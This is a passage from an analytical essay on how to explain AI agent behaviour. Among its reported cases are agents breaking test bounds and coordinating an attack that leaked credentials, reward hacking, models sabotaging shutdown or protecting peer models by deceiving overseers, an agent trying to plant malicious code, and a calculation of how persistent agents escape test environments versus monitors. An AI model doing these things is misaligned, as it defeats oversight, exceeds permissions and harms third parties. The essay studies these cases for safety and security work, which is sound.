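The account then describes two earlier training tasks. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In the other, an agent had to give a post a particular time on a mock social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI reviewed old chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model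 and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on.

OpenAI explains the messages in a similar way. It trains its models to divide work among several agents and share information through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit into settings where the tool was switched off. Agents in training sometimes left notes in shared systems, and other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. In May 2026, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data, rose sharply.

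This mechanistic description, unlike the list of stated reasons, explains why so many agents had the same idea, but it is still an explanation after the fact. Rewards probably strengthened the behaviour, but a model may also probe its surroundings more because it has become more capable or because later tasks are more often broken. A second training run that penalised such episodes would help to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI does not describe one.

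In line with its diagnosis, OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, monitoring chains of thought during training and testing, and rewarding models for staying within bounds. It also reports that a model's tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1 per cent of its original level when the model ran with the software and system prompt (the standing instructions) that OpenAI uses for its coding product. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, but so large a drop suggests that training did not make the model behave this way in all circumstances.

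A low rate of attacks per agent may protect a group less than it seems to. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them, which made them available to hundreds of others. With 7 attackers instead of 700, one could still have done this.

### A civilisation or a badly built test?

The titles of two essays show how differently the incident can be described. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, suggests a society with its own history, while Eryk Salvaggio's *Models don't go rogue* suggests that the word "rogue" is a mistake. The record gives some support to both ideas.

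The agents on the board developed something like institutions. They used agreed words to claim a job, ask others to wait or block a plan. On 10 July, one agent found the main list of messages too crowded and created an inbox for itself, which others copied. Another agent had made a mailbox five hours earlier but never received a message there. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several results that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone.

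A list of individual motives can't explain how one agent's discovery became an attack by 700 agents, but a description of the group can. The corresponding remedy is to cut or monitor the channel between agents. But comparing the group to a society can mislead, because human societies don't consist of near copies. The agents often understood very cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because most of them were instances of one model with similar tasks. Similarly, 18 of Anthropic's agents had chosen the same branch name. The agents' rules also worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as consent. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the agents they used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

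The attack ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. The group had found little of use about the scorer by then, so interest might have faded anyway, but it didn't collapse through conflict or a loss of trust.

The other reading is that the test itself caused the incident. OpenAI gave agents tasks that nobody could complete, started them together, let many run for days and connected them all to one service. This could go wrong without any agent turning against its makers. The best evidence for this reading is that agents built a message board more than once. They had built an earlier one in the same service in May and June. OpenAI erased it on 6 July, when it rebuilt the service after a break-in by agents, and restarted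 its cyber evaluations the next day. By 8 July, agents had built another. The conditions and the models were evidently enough, without a particular founder or a shared history. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

On this view, the remedy is to repair the test. OpenAI's own figures suggest that removing the unsolvable tasks, and changing nothing else, would leave the board nearly empty. But the faulty test does not explain everything the agents did. An agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90 per cent joined in, some after noting that the attack was out of bounds. Finding out how much of this behaviour came from the models would require running other models through the same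 faulty test.

### Why did some agents give up their own task?

Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn something, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass.

Some agents took a risk by leaving a small program running to report on the scorer after they had submitted their work and shut down. A fault in the program could have made them fail, and they would never see the result. Other agents deliberately crashed the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load instead. If it did not, they had no way to get the original back. One agent volunteered to try to trigger a reset and was not heard from again, and others on the board then warned against repeating the test.

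Altruism, as Hamilton and economists use the term, is the obvious explanation. Several of these agents used the word or something close to it. Expecting repayment does not explain the reports on the scorer, because an agent that has shut down cannot collect a favour.

But many of the agents had little left to lose. Those that had seen their flag by the wrong route called themselves "poisoned", because they believed the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. The coordinators knew this and appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

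The utility formula for spite shows how much this matters. Let *q* be an agent's chance of passing if it carries on, and suppose that the experiment would reduce this to zero. The experiment would raise the chances of *n* other agents by *d* each. If the agent values another's success at *w* times its own, so that *w* is the negative of the spite weight *a*, it volunteers when

*w* × *n* × *d* > *q*

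Suppose the information would raise each of 200 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point, so that *n* × *d* is 2. An agent with an even chance of passing volunteers only if *w* is above 0.25. A poisoned agent that thinks it has a one in a hundred chance volunteers if *w* is above 0.005. Its sacrifice would show that it gave others some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

What the agents wrote fits this calculation fairly well. An agent named KAM1196A had promised to run one of these experiments, then tried to put it off. Another agent reminded it that it was poisoned and claimed that the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that the information was valuable to many and that its own prospects were already poor, and it apparently went ahead. A different agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after concluding that its own utility was "maybe already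 near zero". It seems to have given more weight to its remaining chances than to its remaining budget.

By contrast, the agent that had invented the method of reporting on the scorer had something to lose, because it was more than 90 per cent confident that its evidence about the flag was right. Minutes before submitting, it removed its own reporting program because the risk to its task seemed too great. This is a single case, but we would expect it if concern for others was real and fairly weak.

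Having little to lose makes a sacrifice smaller but gives an agent no reason to make one, so it cannot be the whole explanation. A poisoned agent with no interest in the others could just as well have submitted its work and stopped.

The agents may have acted because they were asked to. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board to be instructions. KAM1196A wrote at one point that it should obey the collective. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinator. An agent that treats any assignment as binding would crash its own program if asked, just as it would rename a file. However, KAM1196A stalled for time and other agents vetoed proposals, so a request alone did not determine whether an agent complied.

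When agents received a request that was also supposed to help many others, concern for others and obedience led to the same act. An experimenter could separate these motives by taking agents that have a good chance of passing and giving them either the request or the supposed benefit to others, but not both.

| What the agent reads | Agent that cares about the others' success | Agent that treats requests as instructions |
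|---|---|---|
| The experiment would help hundreds, and another agent asks for it | volunteers | volunteers |
| The experiment would help hundreds, and nobody asks | volunteers | carries on with its task |
| Another agent asks, but the result would help nobody | carries on with its task | volunteers |

Part of the incident resembles the second row. The first reports on the scorer came on 9 July, after one agent had posted the idea and before the main coordinator assigned anyone to recruit volunteers. Many agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. This counts against obedience as a complete explanation, but it doesn't establish concern, because an agent might contribute out of habit whenever it sees a group at work. An agent acting from habit should keep contributing even after it learns that all the others have finished and can no longer use its help, whereas an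 agent acting from concern should stop.

There are no figures for how often agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe many volunteers but don't estimate what share of the agents asked agreed, and the recruiters chose agents that were likely to agree. Researchers could use the transcripts to estimate this share by finding every request to run a risky experiment. They could also record how each agent rated its own chances and check whether agents agreed less often as those chances improved.

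Training to collaborate is a different kind of explanation, because it could have produced concern, obedience or habit. In OpenAI's official set-up, several agents work on parts of one task. An agent that abandons its own part to help the others may lose nothing, since only the shared result matters. If the research model learned to collaborate under those conditions and then met agents with separate tasks, it may have continued as if they all shared one. It would then not have treated helping them as a sacrifice. As with Perrault and Wilder's results, the interpretation depends on where one instance's payoff ends and another's begins.

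Testing this would require giving the same choice to versions of the model saved before and after its training in collaboration. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI still holds saved versions of the model and could run the comparison in a sealed environment. Outsiders can learn something from the 122 transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that used the board. If those agents volunteered about as often as the research model's agents did when their prospects were equally poor, nothing specific to the research model's training would be needed to explain the sacrifices.

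## Has assuming motives made predictions about AI systems better or worse?

Sean Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026) that people predict AI agents better if they think of them as roughly human. During the Hugging Face incident, he writes, some agents let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves, some did work that helped the group but not themselves, some formed a hierarchy of planners and executors, and some argued or refused to cooperate. He argues that thinking of agents as human-like explains all four behaviours "out of the box", whereas thinking of them as ordinary programs requires a new theory for each.

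Like Dennett, Goedecke points to a chess program, whose moves are easiest to explain by what it is trying to do. He doesn't claim that agents feel anything. He also argues that this approach should work for AI models because they learn from human writing and companies then train them to have a personality, so human patterns of behaviour may turn up even where nobody trained for them.

A description in terms of goals can also apply to events an observer has never seen before. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined computer monitoring a petrol station. It has seen a stranger ask a customer for directions, and a customer run from a burning car. It now sees a customer run away as a stranger approaches. If it can infer that the customer felt threatened, it can call for help without knowing what a carjacking is. This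 is only a worked example, though, and it concerns people, whose reasons for running away are familiar.

### Was it a prediction?

Goedecke wrote in September about events in July, so his four explanations came after the fact. He does say that his side arguably predicted self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009, and links to an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. But that essay is mainly about whether a society of rational people could defend itself in a war. Yudkowsky expects them to share the danger because they reason well, not because they are like ordinary humans. Goedecke also points out that sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. They were wrong about what agents would be able to do, but he concedes in a footnote that this may have little to do with how human agents are.

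The view that the agents are human-like could also have fitted the opposite behaviour. People hoard information, let others do the work and abandon their colleagues, so the agents would have seemed human too if they had kept their discoveries to themselves. Goedecke's list includes both cooperation and refusal, and the agents that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's migration experiment also behaved in a recognisably human way.

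The human-like view still has some value, because an event can support a view even if it wasn't confidently expected under that view. Suppose self-sacrifice has a probability of 50 per cent under the human-like view and 5 per cent under a rival view. An observer who initially considers the two views equally likely, and then sees agents sacrifice themselves, should give the human-like view a probability of about 91 per cent.

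That result depends on the choice of rival explanation. Goedecke's rival is the "stochastic parrot" view that language models only recombine text by its statistics. OpenAI's explanation, that training taught the models to persist and to divide work among themselves, is a stronger rival. If it also makes sacrifice 50 per cent likely, seeing a sacrifice favours neither view. OpenAI's explanation came after the fact too, but testing a model that had read the same human text and had no training in collaboration could distinguish the two. Goedecke would expect that model to organise itself in much the same way.

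In some cases, thinking of agents as people leads to wrong predictions. Thirty programmers who start work at the same moment would be very unlikely to choose the same branch name 18 times, as Anthropic's agents did. A person would rarely mistake their own messages for a twin's. Predicting these failures requires knowing that the agents are copies of one model and that each uses its context to work out who wrote what.

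### Wikipedia's fighting bots

An older dispute shows how a word that suggests a motive can mislead readers about what a count means. Wikipedia's bots are programs, much simpler than today's agents, that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions over roughly the encyclopedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human editor undid other people's edits 3 times. The paper described "fights" that sometimes lasted for years.

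Tsvetkova and colleagues didn't consider the bots hostile. They call them "predictable automatons" and suggest that the reverts arose because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. They also note that bots make far more edits than people do. Relative to the number of edits, reverts on English Wikipedia were about 40 times as common among people as among bots. Even so, "fight" implies that each bot was working against the other, which turned out to be mostly wrong.

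In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined what Wikipedia bots were doing when they reverted each other. One of their examples concerns a redirect, a page that sends readers to an article with a different title. In February 2009, an editor changed the spacing in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. An old redirect now led to another redirect instead of the article, so a bot named Xqbot pointed it at the new title. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back. A bot named DarknessBot then repaired the redirect, which returned it to exactly its state before Xqbot's edit.

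A program that counts reverts records this as DarknessBot undoing Xqbot's work. But both bots used the same code for this task, and either would have made the other's edit. If one had been switched off, the other would have made both repairs itself, so the edits were not a fight between them. The page would have kept changing back and forth until the human editors agreed on the title.

Geiger and Halfaker examined 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that article. Half the reverts undid edits that were more than 62 days old. Maintaining redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts. They conclude that at most 4 per cent of the reverts were real conflicts, and probably only about 0.5 per cent.

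The earlier paper had found that bots reciprocated reverts more than people did. On English Wikipedia, 46 per cent of the bot pairs in its data had reverted each other, compared with 9 per cent of the human pairs. This is compatible with the later finding, because the figures include reverts anywhere in the encyclopedia. Two link-repairing bots that work through a huge number of pages will probably each undo one of the other's edits at some point, on different pages and for unrelated reasons.

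Reverts between bots peaked in 2013, when a single bot, Addbot, undid 146,614 edits by other bots to English Wikipedia in 20 days. The links between articles in different languages had moved to a central database, and Addbot was deleting the old copies with the approval of Wikipedia's editors. Anyone who treated reverts as a measure of hostility would have mistaken this work for the worst conflict in the site's history. Tsvetkova and colleagues had inferred from their functional explanation that moving the links would have ended most of the conflict they observed, and reverts between bots did fall sharply after 2013.

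Some of the conflicts were real. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete part of the references it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources" throughout, because its developer had built it to rescue sources. Assuming a motive would not have explained even this conflict, since the two bots' developers agreed about what should happen and one of them only had to fix the bug.

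CyberBot II's summaries are also a reason for caution about Geiger and Halfaker's method, which sorted reverts largely by such summaries. They checked random samples against the actual edits, so a large error is unlikely. However, they define conflict narrowly. Someone who cares about wasted work might be more critical of two bots that repeatedly repair the same link, even if neither opposes the other.

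### Signing apes and scheming models

Unlike the Wikipedia bots, language models can write down reasons of their own, which makes it more tempting to attribute motives to them. In July 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, criticised research on scheming. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

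A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a sign of language, but they had not worked out how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange, with no grammar. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

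Terrace argued that Nim kept signing until he got what he wanted. He denied that Nim had language but still assumed that Nim wanted an orange, and this assumption makes it possible to predict when Nim would stop signing. The ape researchers' mistake was to attribute too sophisticated an ability, and Terrace could correct it while still describing Nim by his goals.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar mistakes in work on AI. One study reported how often models cheated at chess by hacking the game. It counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such a move could just be a bad one. Another study showed that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. But a model that can sort transcripts may not apply the distinction to its own situation.

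They also suggest replacing the frightening story in an experiment with a harmless one. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between them. A model that wavers between finishing its task and shutting down may be doing the same thing. If models waver equally often in both stories, assuming a survival motive adds nothing to the prediction. If they waver more when their own shutdown is at stake, the difference still needs explaining.

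Summerfield and colleagues think researchers can use language about beliefs and goals, as long as the conditions for each word are met. To call a model deceptive, for instance, a researcher should first show that it keeps an accurate representation of the truth while it misleads someone.

They also answer some objections they expect from the researchers they criticise. They concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly. They accept that a chain of thought describing scheming is suggestive, but not that it can be taken literally. They reject the argument that the stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because how bad an outcome would be should not change how likely we think it is. This is correct, and a cautious person can easily accept it, because one can think that a model has a 5 per cent chance of scheming and still take precautions.

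Another of the paper's answers has held up less well. The paper argues that a capability for scheming is much less dangerous without a tendency to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. A reader who took this to describe the models of the time would have expected them to follow a clear rule, but a year later, most of the agents active on the message board when the Hugging Face attack took off ignored one. The paper did not predict that models would follow such rules, and it says explicitly that scheming may be possible.

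Palisade Research, the non-profit that produced the chess study and a well-known study of shutdown, partly agrees with this kind of criticism. Its researchers accept that finding a behaviour once doesn't explain why a model does it or when it will do it again. They also think readers are right to ask how many prompts a team tried before it got a striking result. They say the result in the shutdown study came from about the second thing they tried.

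### Why did some models resist shutdown?

Palisade had reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. One explanation was that the models had acquired a drive to survive. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by changing the instructions, and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

In their version, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a command to receive maths problems one at a time, and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that running the command again would shut the model down. A model that ran the command as instructed would therefore never submit its answers. The table shows how often Gemini ran the command immediately, in 1,000 episodes of each kind, and what we would expect under each of two explanations.

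| Situation | Ran the command at once | If the model values survival for its own sake | If it is trying to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% | resists | resists, or saves its work first |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% | resists | may be unsure which instruction matters more |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% | may still resist | complies |
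| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% | resists more | complies |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% (complied) | resists | complies |

The results fit a goal of finishing the task much better than they fit a drive to survive. The last row is especially useful because the researchers returned to the original instructions and removed only the conflict with the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three situations.

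The first figure is less alarming than it looks because the researchers counted anything other than running the command immediately as a failure to comply, even if the model only saved its answers before shutting down. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may come from telling Gemini how to accept a shutdown it was not resisting. Gemini had sometimes treated issuing no command as the way to accept the shutdown, so when the researchers clarified the priority, they also told it to keep running the command.

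A perfect score in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim their instructions would work everywhere. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models' behaviour depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. A strong drive to survive should not depend on where the instruction appears.

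By then the two teams disagreed less than the public argument suggested. Palisade's researchers say that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that they too think the models were mainly trying to complete the task. So both teams explain the behaviour by a goal. The goal of handing in the answers explains why Gemini tried to submit early or to disable the shutdown program instead of, say, repeating the last problem. The ambiguous instructions set off the behaviour but don't explain why it took these forms.

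A commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought the researchers' conclusion was too comforting. The commenter argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model will keep discovering this, and a clear instruction may outweigh the discovery only in one case. The commenter added that nobody can write instructions in advance against every harmful way of pursuing a goal. One of the researchers replied that the models had shown this reasoning only in a narrow form, when shutdown interfered with their current task. He saw no evidence here of a general tendency, though he didn't rule one out.

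The experiment can't settle this disagreement about what will happen in new situations. In every row of the table, the model had been asked in some form to shut down, so a mild preference for survival that gives way to any instruction would not show up. An experimenter could test for such a preference by letting a model with no unfinished task choose between continuing and shutting down, and telling it that either is fine. The choice would have to matter to the model, as in Perrault and Wilder's menus.

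### Models that protect other models

The same problem arises for loyalty. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, reports that models sometimes disobey instructions in order to keep another model from being shut down. All eight models tested did this in some form, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. They gave misleading information, interfered with shutdown procedures, or complied only when they expected someone to be watching. The rate reached 99 per cent in the most extreme case, which is a poor guide to the typical rate.

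The researchers never told a model to protect its peer, but only gave it information about its past interactions with that peer. Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention peer preservation and that the model learned about the situation from documents it read while doing its task. The model was therefore not simply obeying an instruction, but it may have treated the documents as a story in which a loyal character would save its friend, and continued that story. Summerfield and colleagues raise this possibility about other experiments.

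Fortune reports that the team considers several explanations, including patterns learned from human writing, a general aversion to harming other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity". These explanations lead to different predictions. A model with an aversion to harm should protect a person's interests about as readily as another model's. A model acting out of solidarity should protect an AI more readily than a person in the same position. A model that is merely reluctant to do anything irreversible should also hesitate to delete a valuable database that no agent depends on.

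Models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, although deleting either would be equally final. This counts against the explanation that they are merely reluctant to delete things, because their behaviour depended on what they had read about the peer. But the models could have been acting out of gratitude, continuing a story about a deserving colleague, or judging that a cooperative model is more useful to keep. An experimenter could test the last explanation by telling the models that the peer will never do any work again. Adding an instruction that shutdown takes priority, like Google DeepMind's, would show how easily the tendency to protect peers can be overridden.

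If models generally felt solidarity with one another, we might also have expected less trouble in Anthropic's migration experiment. The cases aren't strictly comparable, because those agents had incompatible tasks and at first knew nothing about one another. Still, someone who had read only about peer preservation would probably have predicted the wrong outcome. We can't use solidarity to predict what a group of agents will do unless we also know when they will put their tasks ahead of it.

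### Two ways to be wrong

Students of animal behaviour have argued about this for more than a century. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called Morgan's canon, the rule that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. His terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him learn this slowly, by chance and repetition, but a visitor might have thought that Tony understood latches.

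Morgan's canon warns against attributing too much to animal minds. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought his colleagues feared this so much that they made the opposite mistake, which he named "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. He argued that if a chimpanzee and a person behave alike after a fight, the simplest assumption is that similar processes are at work, because the two species are closely related.

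Language models share no ancestry with us, so de Waal's argument doesn't apply to them directly. Goedecke's point about human text could replace it, but it is weaker, because common descent passes on the organs that produce behaviour as well as the behaviour, while training on text rewards a model for producing what people would write, by whatever process works. Such training gives us reason to expect human-like behaviour in situations that people often write about, and less reason to expect it where being a copy or having a limited context affects what a model does.

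Morgan's canon is also hard to apply to models, because it is unclear which faculties are lower. For an animal, the urge to survive seems more basic than weighing two conflicting instructions. But a language model has been trained most in following instructions, and a survival drive would be more surprising. Morgan knew how Tony had learned to open the gate, whereas people who study a commercial model usually have no such record of its training and have to vary the situation instead.

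Morgan later added that his rule doesn't exclude a higher explanation if there is independent evidence for it. This qualification is useful for AI agents. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident are independent evidence that some agents understood the limits they broke, but they aren't evidence that the agents hated anyone.

### Which questions has each description answered well?

Assuming a goal has worked best for predicting how a single agent will respond to an obstacle and when it will stop. Gemini tried to save its answers when a shutdown threatened them, and complied with the shutdown once it had submitted them. A goal, combined with a mistaken belief about the scorer, also explains why OpenAI's agents kept searching after they had the flag.

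Functional descriptions have done better than motives on questions about quantity and groups. Someone who knew what Wikipedia's bots were for could explain why reverts would rise or fall, and which change would make no difference. Functional descriptions also work better for duplicated names and flooded queues, which can occur even when every agent has a sensible goal.

Mechanistic descriptions have been most useful for asking whether a behaviour will carry over to other tasks. The clearest case is the "desperate" vector in Claude, which affected both blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. This is also the best result so far for describing a model with an emotion word, but it came from measuring and changing the model's activations, so observers who only read an agent's transcript can't assume the same accuracy.

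Motives inferred from behaviour alone have a poorer record. The assumption that models value survival as an end in itself failed the most careful test described here, and "fighting" misdescribed nearly all the reverts on Wikipedia. Loyalty between models remains possible. But critics of assuming motives can bias the comparison by choosing cases in which a motive has already failed, just as Goedecke chose one in which it seemed to succeed.

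A fairer comparison would collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Two groups of forecasters could receive the same description of a planned experiment with several agents. One group would reason from what the agents are likely to want and feel, the other from their instructions, permissions and earlier runs. Both would give probabilities for the answers to the same questions, such as whether an agent locks another out, whether it stops when the threat is gone, and how many agents make the same mistake. Scoring each type of question separately would show where assuming motives helps. The comparison should also include some runs in which nothing unusual happens, so that forecasters who predict conspiracies too readily lose points.

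## Which kind of description serves security work better?

Security teams have to choose safeguards for AI agents before anyone has settled what the agents are like. Engineers who guard against accidents mostly ignore intent, while analysts who guard against attackers have long treated it as central. Groups of agents can cause both kinds of trouble, sometimes in the same incident.

### Means, motive and opportunity

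A threat assessment usually combines capability (what could this person or group do?), opportunity (could they reach the target?) and intent (would they try?). An attack needs all three, so a defender can prevent it by removing any one of them. Insider-risk analysts pay special attention to motive because employees and others with access often already have the capability and opportunity. They look for signs such as debt, resentment or outside pressure when deciding whom to watch.

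METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies the same scheme to agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR uses "motive" only to describe how likely agents are to attempt harmful actions, not what they feel.

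Motive, as insider-risk analysts use it, carries over less well to AI agents. Watching one suspicious individual makes little sense when thousands of instances share the same weights. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, also point out that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities are transient. But they think several safeguards against human insiders carry over well. Two of these work without knowing anyone's motive: giving each worker only the permissions the job requires, and preventing anyone from both starting and approving an important action.

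The number of instances also changes how much intent matters. Suppose one run in a thousand leads to an attempted break-in. If a company runs a thousand instances that behave independently, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one attempt. A defender who runs agents on that scale should plan for an attempt even if almost every instance is harmless.

### Nineteen actions outside the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted what its test agents had done without addressing their intent. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a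 real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Two analysts who have the rules of a test can agree that an action was out of scope without agreeing on why the agent took it. AISI needed a measure that didn't depend on the agents' motives because it could not yet say to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

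The count is less useful for comparing models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope (21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 with Sol and none of the 44 with five other models. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The count also gives every action the same weight, however serious it was.

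AISI did explain the actions by referring to a goal, saying that the agents were trying to complete their task and that deception was a by-product. It also lists contributing conditions: the task was hard, some prompts wrongly implied that it had no solution within the rules, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the agents had no specific instruction against deceiving people online. The faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the information to solve the task as intended.

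The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the stories in which a genie grants a wish literally. The label implies that an AI pursues a goal without the limits that people took for granted, but without ill will.

Other experts disagree about where the fault lies. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute traces the behaviour to reward hacking and to the people who set up the test. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says, and she worries that the phrase "going rogue" hides those people's decisions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, stresses that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful. He thinks the tendency may be hard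 to remove.

Mitchell's account fits the permissive set-up, but Hobbhahn's better explains how AISI's request for an attack on a simulated network led to an attempt to deceive a real maintainer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the recent incidents at several organisations began with different failures but all involved a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring would help whether Mitchell or Hobbhahn is right.

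### Planning for an opponent that adapts

If an agent looks for another route when something blocks it, a defender should plan for it as they would for a burglar, who may try a window if the front door is locked. This applies regardless of what, if anything, the agent feels. People who call such behaviour a malfunction are likely to fix only the route the agent used, as a plumber would seal a leak.

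Closing one escape route may achieve little against an agent that tries them all. Suppose ten routes lead out of a test environment and each works 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If a fault sends an agent down one route at random, the agent gets out 30 per cent of the time, and closing one route reduces this to 27 per cent. An agent that tries every route in turn gets out 97 per cent of the time, and closing one route reduces this only to 96 per cent. Even with nine routes closed, it still gets out 30 per cent of the time.

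If the defender leaves all ten routes open but installs a monitor that catches half of all failed attempts and ends the run at the first catch, the persistent agent's chance of success falls from 97 to 46 per cent. With these figures, monitoring reduces that chance far more than closing one or two routes would. The defender can work this out from the agent's goal and persistence without deciding whether the agent is hostile.

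AISI's case supports planning this way. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, so blocking one account might not have stopped it. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer-grained limits on internet access. It also says containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

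A better-known example, the second message board that OpenAI's agents built, is weaker evidence of an opponent adapting to a defence than it seems. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. If the instances that built the second board had no information about the first, no agent had adapted to the deletion. A single patch would be inadequate in either case, but if agents are adapting, the defender has to watch for the next route, whereas if the same conditions produced both boards, the defender has to change those conditions. Investigators could check whether the founders of the second board ever mentioned the first.

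Anderson also argues that deleting groups of agents favours those that are hardest to find and remove, so surviving groups become more covert and persistent. This could happen without any agent intending it. But selection requires one group to pass something on to the next, and instances that start afresh inherit nothing from a deleted board. Anderson suggests that records of these incidents could enter later training data, though he does not expect a large effect.

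Training agents to expect opponents can also cause harm. Anderson describes how Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it removed both for Opus 4.8. It is unclear which mattered more. Defenders can still design barriers and monitors for an opponent without training agents to treat one another as opponents.

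### Harm that no agent intends

Looking for an opponent helps little when there isn't one, but the causal model that Reid and colleagues use doesn't require one. A *risk factor* is a condition that makes failure more likely, such as giving several agents access to the same files. It can lead to a *failure mode*, a specific way in which the system fails, which then has consequences. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the damage once the failure has begun. For the server agents, the shared settings file is a risk factor, the cycle of edits is the failure, and the gaps in the auditors' log are the consequence.

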